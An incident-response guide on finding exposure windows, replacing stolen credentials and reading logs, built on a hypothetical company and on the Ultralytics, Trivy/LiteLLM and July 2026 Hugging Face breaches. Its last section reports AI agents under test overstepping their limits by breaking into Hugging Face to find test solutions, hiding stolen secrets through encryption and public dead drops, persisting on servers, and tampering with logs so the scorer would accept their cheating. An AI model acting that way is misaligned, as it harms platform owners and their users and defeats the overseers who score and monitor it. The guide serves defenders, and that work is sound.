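Larkfield has to revoke the credential first and then find the exposure window, the period in which a stranger could have used it. Suppose that on 4 February 2026 an engineer commits a notebook containing a Hugging Face write token to Larkfield's public GitHub repository. On 10 March the engineer notices and deletes the line. On 14 October a researcher reports the token, which still works, and Larkfield revokes it within the hour.

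The window runs from 4 February to 14 October. Deleting the line in March did not end it, because anyone could still read the earlier version in the Git history. The window does not start when the researcher found the token, because other people may have searched sooner. If the repository had been private until May, the window would start on the day it became public. If the token had been in a container image, the window would start when someone published the image.

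Sometimes the owner can find only a copy of the token in a dataset, not the original leak. Ayrey traced one key for a blockchain service from a conversation with ChatGPT into 1,131 datasets. The token was public by the dataset's date, but it may have leaked years earlier. The safest starting point for the investigation is therefore the day the owner created the credential, as nobody can have stolen it before then.

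### Listing what the token could change

Larkfield's list has to include larkfield/triage, the engineer's personal repositories, and the repositories of two other organisations where the engineer has write access. Larkfield can't review the other organisations' repositories itself, so it has to notify them and give them the dates.

The list has to include every organisation the engineer belonged to during the window, not just the current ones that Hugging Face will show. If the engineer left one of the two organisations in June, its repositories still need checking for February to June. According to Hugging Face's *Audit Logs*, organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans have a record of when members joined, left or changed role. Other organisations have to rely on old emails and people's memories.

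A thief who could change a Space's code could also have read its secrets, so every Space on the list adds more credentials to replace. Larkfield should also replace the database password and the OpenAI key in its web page, even if the page's commits look clean, because the thief may have restored the original code and rewritten the branch's history to leave out the change.

### Reviewing the commits

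The review of larkfield/triage can start by counting uploads of new weights. The pipeline retrains the model every Sunday and the window is exactly 36 weeks long, so Larkfield should find 36 uploads by the pipeline. It has to explain any other upload, and any Sunday without a pipeline upload.

The count alone is not enough, because a thief could commit altered weights on a Sunday evening under the pipeline's name. Git takes a commit's date from the computer that made it, so a thief can also choose the date. Larkfield therefore needs a record from outside the repository. If the build system logged the commit hash after each run, Larkfield can check all 36 hashes against the history. A commit without a matching run came from outside the pipeline. If an expected hash is missing, somebody has replaced part of the history.

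Commits by people take longer to check. Larkfield can ask each named author whether they made the change and look for a message or task from that day that mentions it. Changes to the tokenizer, configuration file and application code are worth reading line by line, because they are short and a harmful edit may be visible. Nobody can spot a malicious change by reading several billion weights, so Larkfield would need to compare a suspicious weights file with a trusted copy or, if it has none, test how the model behaves.

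Researchers who test a leaked token can leave confusing traces. Lasso's "test" repository in Meta's organisation would have looked like an intruder's work to anyone who hadn't read Lasso's message. Larkfield should ask the person who reported its token for a list of what they did with it and when. In a comment published in Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528*, Microsoft says that using a token to access other people's data breaks the rules of its bounty programme, and that researchers may report a link they suspect without using it.

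### When the logs do not go back far enough

A commit history records only changes to files, so responders need access logs to find out who read a private model or copied the token. These logs often cover just a fraction of the time the token was exposed.

*Access, capture, and consume your audit logs* says that GitHub keeps most events for up to six months, but pushes, pulls and clones for only seven days. When Larkfield checks on 14 October, the record of who cloned its repository goes back only to 7 October. The token had been public for eight months by then, so Larkfield will never know how many people have a copy.

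The list of events in Hugging Face's audit log covers changes to settings, members and secrets, and the creation or deletion of repositories, but not ordinary commits or downloads. The log would therefore not record a download of every private model in the organisation, although it would record the creation of a repository like Lasso's "test". To find out about downloads, an owner would have to ask Hugging Face whether it keeps other records.

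Azure can log much more, but Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* explains that it does not collect or store detailed logs until the customer creates a setting for them. Reads, writes and deletions are separate categories, so an owner may have logs of one without the others. Microsoft lists the caller's address, the type of authentication and a hash of the token among the log fields. The hash would let investigators find every logged request made with a particular link.

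A log of reads through the link in robust-models-transfer would have been hard to interpret, because every legitimate visitor downloaded the models with the same link a thief would have used. A log of writes would have been far more useful, because visitors had no reason to upload anything. A write from an unfamiliar address would have been a strong sign of tampering.

Neither Microsoft nor Wiz says whether detailed logging was on. Without it, Microsoft would have had only Azure's summary figures, which Wiz says the service keeps for up to 93 days by default. On the day of the revocation, those figures would have gone back to 23 March 2023, covering less than a tenth of the window. They would have held no trace of a model overwritten in 2021.

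A company that reports no evidence of misuse may have searched complete logs, or it may have had no logs to search. The first case justifies much more confidence, so a useful notice states what period the logs cover and which actions they record. For example, Larkfield could write that it matched all 36 weight uploads to its build records but has no record of who downloaded its private models between February and October.

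Larkfield has to act as if someone used the token during the uncovered period. It can restore changed files from a trusted copy made before 4 February. If someone copied a private model, Larkfield can't undo that, and it should assume that any password or customer email in its private repositories is no longer secret. If it had downloaded its audit logs every month and kept them where the engineer's token couldn't access them, it would at least have a record of settings and membership changes for the whole window.

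## Ultralytics 2024 and LiteLLM 2026: attacks through the software pipeline

A stranger can copy a credential that never appears in public code. A pipeline that publishes software needs a publishing credential, and other programs running in the same pipeline may be able to read it. In December 2024 and March 2026, intruders exploited pipelines to put malicious code into two Python packages popular with AI developers: Ultralytics, which detects objects in images, and LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI services from different companies. Both projects distribute their packages through the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python's installers download software, but the intruders did not have to break into PyPI.

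### Four malicious versions of Ultralytics

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) lists four malicious versions of Ultralytics that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The publication times below come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

| Version | Published (UTC) | How it reached PyPI | Signed publication record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | The project's own release workflow | Yes |
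| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | The project's own release workflow | Yes |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | Direct upload with a stored token | No |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December | Direct upload with a stored token | No |

Ultralytics built its packages with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running pipelines. One of its workflows started automatically when an outsider proposed a change, and it ran the outsider's code with permission to write to the build cache. This cache stores files from earlier runs for later runs to reuse. The intruder put altered files in the cache, and the release workflow later built them into the package. According to Nesbitt (2026), the maintainers had fixed a flaw in this workflow in August 2024 but reintroduced the flaw ten days after announcing the fix.

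The malicious code was in the files on PyPI but not in the public GitHub repository, so reviewing the source there would not have revealed it (OSV, *PYSEC-2024-154*, 2024). *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that users raised the alarm after noticing that the package differed from the source and that their processors were running at full load.

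The maintainers removed version 8.3.41 after about 12 hours and released 8.3.42 as a fix three and a half hours later, but it contained the same malicious code. ReversingLabs attributes this to the maintainers' failure to locate the compromise, which was still in the build process they used for the new release. They withdrew 8.3.42 after an hour. According to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*, the company's founder, Glenn Jocher, then wrote that the code seemed to enter in the deployment workflow itself, and Ultralytics stopped automatic releases. Version 8.3.43, released later that day, and version 8.3.44 were both clean.

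About 36 hours after the failed repair was removed, the intruder uploaded versions 8.3.45 and then 8.3.46. PyPI traces both to an API token, a long-lived publishing credential that nobody had revoked and that the GitHub workflow could still read. The project no longer needed this token because it had switched to Trusted Publishing, which uses short-lived tokens like those Hugging Face later introduced for pipelines.

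PyPI thinks the old token may have been left over from before the switch. If so, Ultralytics had moved its releases to a new publishing method but never finished the rotation by revoking the old token. ReversingLabs considers it likely that the intruder stole the token during the first attack. Revoking it at any time in those 36 hours would have prevented the second wave, while cleaning the build could not, because the intruder no longer needed the build.

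PyPI advises other projects in this position to replace every long-lived secret, even without evidence of theft. It also planned to look for tokens that stay unused while a project publishes through Trusted Publishing, since their owners can probably revoke them without breaking anything.

### Publication records as evidence

The signed records in the table are called attestations. Each one links a package file, identified by its digest, to the repository and workflow that published it. The signing service, Sigstore, keeps entries in a public log, so outside researchers could check them during the attack.

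The first two malicious versions had attestations from the project's own workflow, which meant that the intruder had not uploaded them with a stolen PyPI token. The malicious code had to come from either the source repository or the build, and investigators later traced it to the cache. The last two versions had no attestations, and no activity in the source repository explained a new release. This pointed to a direct upload, so investigators could look for a stolen token instead of searching the build again.

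Nesbitt instead says that the release workflow used a stored token for the first two versions as well. PyPI's account is more convincing because its staff could examine both the attestations and the uploads.

Ultralytics claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing, a claim Gooding describes as unfounded. The attestations correctly recorded that the project's workflow had published the files, but they could not show that someone had tampered with the cache the workflow used to build them. Attestations are evidence of how a file was published, but neither they nor signatures on models show that a file is safe.

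A missing attestation is suspicious only if the project normally produces attestations. PyPI notes that not all platforms support Trusted Publishing, so some projects still publish with API tokens.

### Trivy and its first rotation

The LiteLLM attack began in Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Teams run Trivy inside their pipelines, where a malicious copy may be able to read the pipeline's credentials. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that over 10,000 GitHub workflows use Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made pipeline step.

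On 27 February 2026, an intruder exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's repository and stole secrets from the machine running it. The secrets included the token of aqua-bot, a service account with access to many of Aqua's repositories. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced credentials. The intruder returned on 19 March, acting as aqua-bot.

In GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the maintainers report that the intruder published a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4, and moved 76 of the 77 version tags of the scanning action to malicious commits. The intruder did the same to all seven tags of setup-trivy, an action that installs the scanner. Projects that requested a version by one of these tags therefore got the intruder's code. It stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. The malicious copies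 were available for three to twelve hours, depending on the component.

The intruder copied the author, dates and message of each original commit onto its replacement, so a reviewer who checked only names and dates would have missed the change. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) lists better clues: GitHub had signed the original commits but not the forgeries, and some forgeries were dated 2021 or 2022 although they followed a commit from March 2026.

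Aqua says that its rotation on 1 March was "not fully comprehensive" and that the intruder kept access through credentials that still worked. The maintainers add in their advisory that they did not revoke all the credentials at once, and that the intruder could have used a valid token to read the new secrets during the few days this took. A rotation can therefore fail if the team misses a credential, or if it replaces them all but leaves an old one valid long enough for the thief to read the replacements.

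Proulx first reported that Aqua had never replaced aqua-bot's token, then corrected this. A scheduled job that used the token failed six times in a row from 28 February and worked again on the evening of 1 March. Aqua probably replaced the token early on 28 February and took about a day and a half to give the job the new one. But the intruder was using the same account 19 days later.

This is consistent with the intruder having copied the replacement, but does not prove it. The maintainers say only that it "could have" happened, and on 20 March Proulx still considered it an open question how the intruder got back in. Robert (2026), an independent commentator, objects that Aqua has not explained how many credentials it missed or why. The admission that the rotation was incomplete is credible, since it reflects badly on Aqua and the intruder did return.

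Proulx reports that by 20 March Aqua had still not replaced at least one important secret, a 2019 signing key for Trivy's Linux packages that was exposed to the malicious release build. Anyone who stole that key could sign other packages as Aqua.

The containment on 19 March also failed. On 22 March, the intruder published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a site for container images, and made internal Aqua repositories public. The maintainers say the intruder had obtained the Docker Hub credentials separately. Proulx had listed a Docker Hub token among the secrets exposed on 19 March, but it is unclear whether the intruder used that one. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, the maintainer itaysk (2026) later announced a full reset that disabled all previously issued credentials.

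### Why replacing credentials one at a time can fail

Suppose a thief steals three secrets from Larkfield: a bot token that allows edits to the pipeline, the publishing token for larkfield/triage, and the key that gives access to customers' emails. The build system keeps all three in one secret store. Before each training run, the pipeline runs a script from the model repository. Each arrow in the graph below means that anyone who controls the first item can control or read the second.

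```
bot token --------> pipeline instructions --+

+--> running pipeline --> secret store
publishing token -> script in repository ---+                              |

v
                                    bot token, publishing token and email key
```

On Monday, Larkfield puts a new publishing token in the store and revokes the old one. The thief uses the bot token to edit the pipeline and reads the new publishing token. On Tuesday, Larkfield replaces the bot token, so the thief uses the new publishing token to change the script, and the next run reveals the new bot token. On Wednesday, Larkfield replaces the email key, and the thief reads that too. The thief now has a working copy of every replacement, even though Larkfield has revoked all the credentials originally stolen.

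Starting with the bot token would not help, because the publishing token also leads to the store. The email key can't change anything in the pipeline, so if the thief had stolen only that key, Larkfield could replace that key alone.

A safer rotation takes away the thief's access before any new secret exists:

1. **Cut access.** Stop every pipeline run, suspend the bot account and end its open sessions. Immediately revoke any stolen token that can change public files, even if this breaks the pipeline.
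2. **Issue from a clean system.** Create the new credentials on a machine the thief never reached, and put them in a store that the old pipeline can't read.
3. **Switch dependents.** Rebuild the pipeline from reviewed instructions with an empty cache, and give each job only the credential it needs.
4. **Revoke.** Cancel all the remaining old credentials, including any that the thief created.
5. **Test.** Try each old credential with the service that issued it and confirm that the service refuses it.

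The pipeline is down until the third step is complete, which makes gradual replacement tempting. Larkfield might miss one Sunday's training run during that downtime. Aqua had a harder choice, because at least 33 workflows used aqua-bot's token.

The final test of whether a token has been revoked has to reach the issuer's server. Hugging Face's old organisation tokens were blocked only in its Python library, which Lasso's researchers could change to get around the block. A failed job is also not enough evidence that an intruder has lost access. Trivy's scheduled job failed, which suggested that the old token no longer worked, but the intruder may already have had the new one.

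### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its pipeline as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer explain how this exposed the publishing credential (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it could fetch a malicious one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for PyPI and for publishing container images. Trivy did not need these credentials but could read them.

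On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the intruder uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that initial evidence suggested the packages were uploaded directly, bypassing the official pipeline. The malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that did not belong to LiteLLM.

LiteLLM at first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. Dholakia and Jaff later described theft through Trivy as their current understanding, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states plainly that the token was exposed through Trivy. None of these accounts gives the time of the theft. Trivy 0.69.4 was available for about three hours on 19 March, and the malicious Docker images were available from 22 March until early the next day. If the theft happened on 19 March, LiteLLM had about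 four days to replace its PyPI credential after Aqua published guidance for users on 20 March. If it happened through the later images, LiteLLM had less than two days.

After the attack, LiteLLM replaced its PyPI, GitHub and Docker credentials, changed its maintainer accounts and paused releases. It brought in the security firm Mandiant and began separating tests, scans and publishing into isolated environments. A new pipeline produced the next clean version, 1.83.0, by 30 March.

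LiteLLM also had to establish which older versions were safe. It had not yet adopted Trusted Publishing, so investigators could not treat a missing attestation as a warning sign. The team instead downloaded 20 earlier PyPI releases, recorded their digests, searched them for known signs of the attack and compared their contents with the matching Git commits. All 20 passed. This comparison can reveal code added during a build or a direct upload but would miss malicious code already in the commit, so LiteLLM checked its main branch separately and reported that it was clean.

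### How many people downloaded it

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and over 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two counts average about 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute, so they differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. One reason to prefer PyPI's figure is that PyPI carried out the quarantine, but PyPI does not explain the discrepancy.

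A responder can avoid the dispute by checking the longest plausible period. LiteLLM tells users to look for installations between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time it had worked with PyPI to delete the packages. The scanning scripts in the same notice stop at 12:44 by default, so users need to extend that limit.

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the latest version automatically. Installations pinned to an older version, including LiteLLM's official container image, were safe. PyPI recommends using lock files, which record the exact version and digest of each package, and waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. Such a wait would have avoided both malicious releases, though it can also delay urgent security fixes.

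Pinning an action to a commit does not pin the other actions it calls. Some projects had pinned Trivy's scanning action to a good commit from before April 2025, but that commit fetched setup-trivy through a movable tag. If they ran the scanning action while that tag pointed to the intruder's code, they ran that code too.

### The organisations downstream

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has high confidence that intruders entered the European Commission's Amazon cloud account directly through the Trivy compromise. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) lists the evidence, which is circumstantial but strong: the intrusion began on 19 March, the intruders misused Amazon credentials, and the Commission was running a compromised version of Trivy at the time.

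The Commission's security team received alerts on 24 March, five days after the theft, and access ended the next day, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). By then, the intruders had taken 340 gigabytes of data (91.7 gigabytes compressed). OODA Loop's *European Commission Confirms Data Breach Linked to Trivy Supply Chain Attack* reports that the data came from websites of 71 clients within the Commission and other EU bodies. The intruders had also used the stolen key to create new access credentials. Revoking only the original key could have left the new credentials working.

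The LiteLLM attack hit Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Meta halted its work with Mercor after the breach, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). The OECD entry treats the exposure of customer data as established, but Fortune describes reports about customers' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed.

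The campaign also reached packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript software, and KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). On 27 March, two malicious versions of the Python package telnyx appeared on PyPI, and PyPI attributes these to a token exposed through Trivy as well.

Some organisations acted before they knew whether they had lost anything. A few Apache Software Foundation projects used Trivy's GitHub action, so the foundation disabled a whole category of previously approved actions while it investigated. It warned projects in its *Trivy Security Incident* notice that this might break their builds.

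In August, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) put the number exposed at over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines. The summary is AI-generated and does not explain how they were counted. Even if the figures are right, they do not show that the intruders used credentials from every organisation counted.

### Copies that remain after a withdrawal

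PyPI's quarantine makes a project hard to install, and deleting a release stops PyPI from supplying it, but neither removes copies that people have already installed. The Trivy maintainers also warn that malicious files may remain in intermediate caches after they remove the originals.

Suppose an engineer rebuilt Larkfield's web page at 11:00 UTC on 24 March. Larkfield had never chosen LiteLLM, but the page used another package that installed it automatically. Hnyk and colleagues found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had no version restriction that would have avoided the attack. Larkfield's build put LiteLLM 1.82.8 into a container image and kept another copy in the build server's cache.

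PyPI deleted the malicious package that afternoon, but copies remained in the image and the package cache. If Larkfield restarts the page, it runs the same image. If it rebuilds the page the next day, the installer may take the malicious package from the cache. Larkfield therefore has to delete the image and the cached package before rebuilding with a known safe version.

Uninstalling a malicious package may not be enough to clean a machine. LiteLLM 1.82.8 included a separate file, litellm_init.pth, and LiteLLM tells users to look for it, remove it and investigate the machine further. On developers' computers, Trivy 0.69.4 installed another program that kept running and checked for more code to download. Larkfield should preserve any evidence it needs and then rebuild the affected machine from a clean system.

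Every machine that ran the package also needs its own list of exposed credentials, since the malicious code could steal whatever was available there. If the engineer had also tested the new image on a laptop, Larkfield's list might look like this:

| Machine | How it ran the malicious code | Credentials to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Started the new image | Hugging Face token, OpenAI key and database password |
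| Build server | Installed and tested the package | Bot token, publishing token and email key |
| Engineer's laptop | Tested the new image with access to local files | Personal Hugging Face token, cloud login and server login keys |

The web page's credentials could give the thief access to customer records. The build server's publishing token could let the thief replace the model, so Larkfield has to keep the pipeline stopped until it finishes the rotation. It also has to check every commit to larkfield/triage since 11:00 on 24 March and warn any other organisation whose repositories the engineer's personal token can change.

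## Hugging Face, July 2026: containing the intrusion and listing the stolen credentials

In July 2026 Hugging Face had to list the credentials exposed on several clusters of servers, after an intruder had spent about two and a half days inside them. Larkfield's list had covered three machines. Hugging Face runs programs called workers that open uploaded datasets, for example to show visitors the first rows. A malicious dataset made one of these workers return its own secrets, and a second flaw let the intruder run code on the workers.

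The intruders were AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out one action after another. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) reports that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and that the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

### From 9 to 27 July

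Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. The times below come from that document, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), and from OpenAI's later technical report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | The first action that investigators recovered |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working user tokens with write access in a public dataset |
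| 11 July, 04:38 | The malicious dataset makes a worker return its secrets |
| 11 July, 19:53 | The agents gain full control of a server |
| 11 July, 20:23 to 21:32 | The agents read a cluster's stored secrets, including one object with 136 keys |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A shared credential gives them control of further clusters |
| 12 July, 09:50 | A forged token works on Hugging Face's storage service |
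| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut network access |

Hugging Face describes a single agent, while OpenAI describes many agents in separate test runs, which shared what they found on an improvised message board. The worker's credentials were on that board by 05:04 on 11 July, 26 minutes after the worker disclosed them. From then on, shutting out one agent would have left others with the same credentials.

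The two companies' times don't always agree. OpenAI puts the first confirmed command on a worker at 16:07 on 11 July, but Delinea lists commands at 10:10 that read a service token. Responders deciding which secrets a worker could have exposed should use the earlier time. The worker had already returned the secrets in its own settings at 04:38, so those should be treated as exposed from then.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about replacing the credentials, the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

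Hugging Face has corrected its timeline since 27 July, and Dubach lists the changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. According to one correction, the whole campaign lasted four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. Another change concerns the only customer content that Hugging Face says the agents accessed. In the extracts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes this content as test solutions stored in five datasets. In the version Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it says only that the five datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the tests.

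### An alert that reached nobody

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security signals, and says that connecting several of them exposed the intrusion. But according to a passage that Delinea quotes, the system gave the alert too low a priority and did not page the on-call team, "costing precious time in the response". noze blames a failure to connect the signals, but the quoted passage says that the software had already combined them into a coherent picture of an attack.

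The agents began reading the cluster's stored secrets on the evening of Saturday, 11 July, and their last recovered action came almost 42 hours later, on Monday. Cutting the network before 20:23 on Saturday would probably have prevented them from getting the 136 keys. Whether that was possible depends on when the first clear signal arrived. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that Hugging Face does not say whether any system recorded or flagged the theft of its signing key.

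Hugging Face says a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This helps only if the software rates the signal as severe, which it failed to do in July. A team can test this by simulating a harmless attack on a Saturday night and checking whether a responder is paged.

### Cutting off the agents

The team identified the dataset worker as the entry point and cut off access. Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that blocking the agents' connections one at a time would have been slow, because the agents could use another route when one closed. They exchanged commands and results through ordinary public services, including more than 100 single-use web addresses, text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself.

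trackr.live reports that the agents had spread self-restarting programs across eleven servers. Deleting these programs would not have been enough either, so Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers. It also wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution.

The agents had also used a stolen key 181 times during the campaign to add machines to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which gives its members access to internal systems. According to Delinea, they ran the VPN software in a mode that kept its identity in memory and sent no diagnostic logs to the vendor, so an investigator would find little on the machines. Replacing a key like this usually stops new machines from joining but does not remove those that have already joined, so responders have to remove each of those as well.

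Hugging Face had to make another repair before replacing credentials. A server rented from a cloud provider can request temporary credentials from an internal address, and Hugging Face's workers could reach that address. An agent running code on a worker could therefore have obtained new credentials repeatedly. Hugging Face has now blocked all its workers from reaching the address. If it had replaced the cloud credentials while an agent still had access to a worker, the agent could have read the replacements, as may have happened to Aqua in March.

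### Matching two sets of logs

Hugging Face's logs recorded activity on its own systems, but the agents directed much of the work from a public code-testing tool they had taken over. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left the tool unsecured. According to the summary quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this outside machine while stopping the intrusion. The summary does not say whether the machine's owner had agreed. Responders should get permission before copying files from someone else's machine, or ask the hosting company to preserve them.

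The investigators extracted commands from the retrieved logs and searched the platform's records for traces of them, particularly the records of the dataset workers and the API. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions this way and sorted them into about 6,280 groups.

Each set of logs can reveal gaps in the other. If the outside log contains a command to join the VPN at 21:23, the VPN's records should show a new machine at about that time. If they don't, the command may have failed, or the VPN may not have logged it. If the VPN shows a new machine at 21:40 but the outside log has no matching command, the outside log may be incomplete, or an employee may have added a laptop. Investigators have to settle each of these cases before they can say which credentials the agents used.

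They also have to distinguish attempts from damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face says the agent made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Someone who read only the names of those requests would conclude that the agent had tried to delete things.

The total of 17,600 actions is a poor measure of the harm, because most of them failed and Delinea counts only 271 in the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems. The total is also a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs.

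A log from a machine under an intruder's control also needs checking because the intruder could have edited it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's test tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring system would accept their cheating. That finding does not concern Hugging Face's logs, but it makes comparing the machine's log with platform records more valuable, since an agent would have had to alter both consistently to hide an action.

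### Secrets that a plain search missed

The investigators searched the recovered material for credentials. According to noze, a plain search found only 25% of the secrets that decoding later revealed. Most of the rest were platform tokens and signed identity tokens.

The agents had cut the stolen data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. The scrambling used XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In binary, the letter "h" is 01101000. With a key of 01010101, XOR turns it into 00111101, the code for "=". Applying the same key again turns "=" back into "h".

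A scanner that looks for the usual Hugging Face token prefix, "hf_", will not find it in scrambled and compressed data. Someone with the key can reverse each step and run the same scanner on the result. Hatagale reports that the agents had leaked their key in their logs, where Hugging Face found it during its analysis.

Even the longer list may be incomplete, since Hugging Face says it decoded most of the agents' data, not all of it. The security firm HiddenLayer separately collected files that the agents had left in two public Hugging Face repositories. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that the agents consistently encrypted harvested secrets there with a stronger, RSA-based method, in which the key that encrypts the data cannot decrypt it. HiddenLayer could not read a significant portion of what it collected. Hugging Face may have been able to read more, since it had logs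 that HiddenLayer lacked.

### How many credentials are missing from the list

Suppose the agents took 400 credentials and a plain search finds only 100. If responders replace only those 100, the other 300 remain usable until they expire, and some of them never expire.

In a real case nobody knows how many credentials were stolen, but another company's findings can help to estimate the number. Suppose the list has 100 credentials, and another company independently finds 20 stolen ones, 5 of which are on the list. The list then seems to contain about a quarter of what the agents took, which suggests a total of 100 × 20 ÷ 5 = 400. The true total is probably higher, because both companies will find unscrambled credentials more easily, so their lists will overlap more than they would by chance.

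OpenAI's discovery of 20 July could have served as such a test. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, but does not say how many it found in all. Willison's summary of a talk by OpenAI suggests that Hugging Face had revoked all of them. OpenAI's report is more specific, so it remains unclear whether the others had been revoked by that day.

A safer method is to list everything the intruder could have read, whether or not it appears in the recovered data. For example, the agents got all 136 keys in one object with a single read, and Delinea identifies two that they went on to use, the VPN key and the shared cluster credential. The other 134 need replacing too, because the agents could have stored them anywhere.

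The search for stolen credentials should include source code. OpenAI says the agents downloaded four private code repositories, at least one with its full history. If a Hugging Face engineer committed a password in 2022 and deleted it a week later, the agents may now have it.

Different credentials need different action:

| Credential | What the agents could do with it | How responders can end its use |
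|---|---|---|
| Worker's database password | Read an internal database | Change it, since it had no expiry date |
| Temporary server credentials | Act as the server | Wait for expiry or block them, and close the address that supplies more |
| 24-hour service tokens | Create containers in the cluster | Wait for expiry or remove the service account |
| VPN key | Add machines to the internal network | Replace it and remove every machine added |
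| Key to the code-hosting application | Obtain tokens that can change internal code | Replace it and revoke the tokens obtained with it |
| Other companies' keys | Use outside services as Hugging Face | Revoke each one with its issuer |

Hugging Face first revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached, then began replacing others as a precaution. According to Delinea, it eventually replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered. After that, it mattered much less if the inventory had missed an infrastructure credential. The inventory was still useful for deciding what to replace first and whom to warn.

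Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials, argues that short-lived credentials would have spared Hugging Face much of this work. They would have helped, but the agents worked fast enough to use many of them before they expired. HiddenLayer found a temporary Amazon credential that the agents had posted publicly two to three hours after it was issued, and that remained valid for another three to four hours.

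Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review their recent account activity. The 14 user tokens that an agent found on 10 July are a separate problem because their owners or someone else had already exposed them in a public dataset. Repairing Hugging Face's servers would not have disabled them.

### Copies that anyone could download

The agents also left stolen credentials where other people could find them. The two repositories that HiddenLayer examined were public throughout the campaign. HiddenLayer's software catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510, all posted in under nine hours on 11 and 12 July. The files included the Amazon credential, several platform tokens and a database credential with no expiry date.

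Someone who had no part in the intrusion could therefore have copied a working credential, and only revoking it would have stopped them from using it.

Deleting the repositories does not remove every copy of the agents' files. Hugging Face automatically sends uploaded files to VirusTotal, a service that checks them for malware, and HiddenLayer reports that the agents' files are still available to VirusTotal's subscribers. Some of these files describe Hugging Face's internal systems, including how one system creates tokens for changing source code. These descriptions remain useful to an attacker until Hugging Face changes the systems, even if it has already replaced the stolen credentials.

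### One credential for many clusters

The credential the agents used at 22:43 on 11 July belonged to an internal connector, a service through which Hugging Face's staff and programs reached its clusters. Every cluster accepted it, and Hugging Face had mistakenly given it full administrative rights. Delinea reports that the agents controlled two clusters within one second of using the credential and then reached most of the others.

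OpenAI describes narrower access than Hugging Face does, with administrator-level rights on one cluster and new containers in others. Hugging Face's account is probably more reliable on the extent of the access, because the company could examine its own clusters for traces of the credential. Responders would have to plan for the wider access either way.

Sharing the credential made the response harder. If ten clusters hold 60 secrets each, a thief who steals a credential shared by all ten can read 600 secrets, rather than the 60 exposed by a credential for a single cluster. Responders also can't revoke just one copy of a shared credential or tell from a log which copy the thief is using.

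Hugging Face shut down the connector and began rebuilding it. Issuing a new shared credential would have been quicker, but anyone who stole it would have had the same access.

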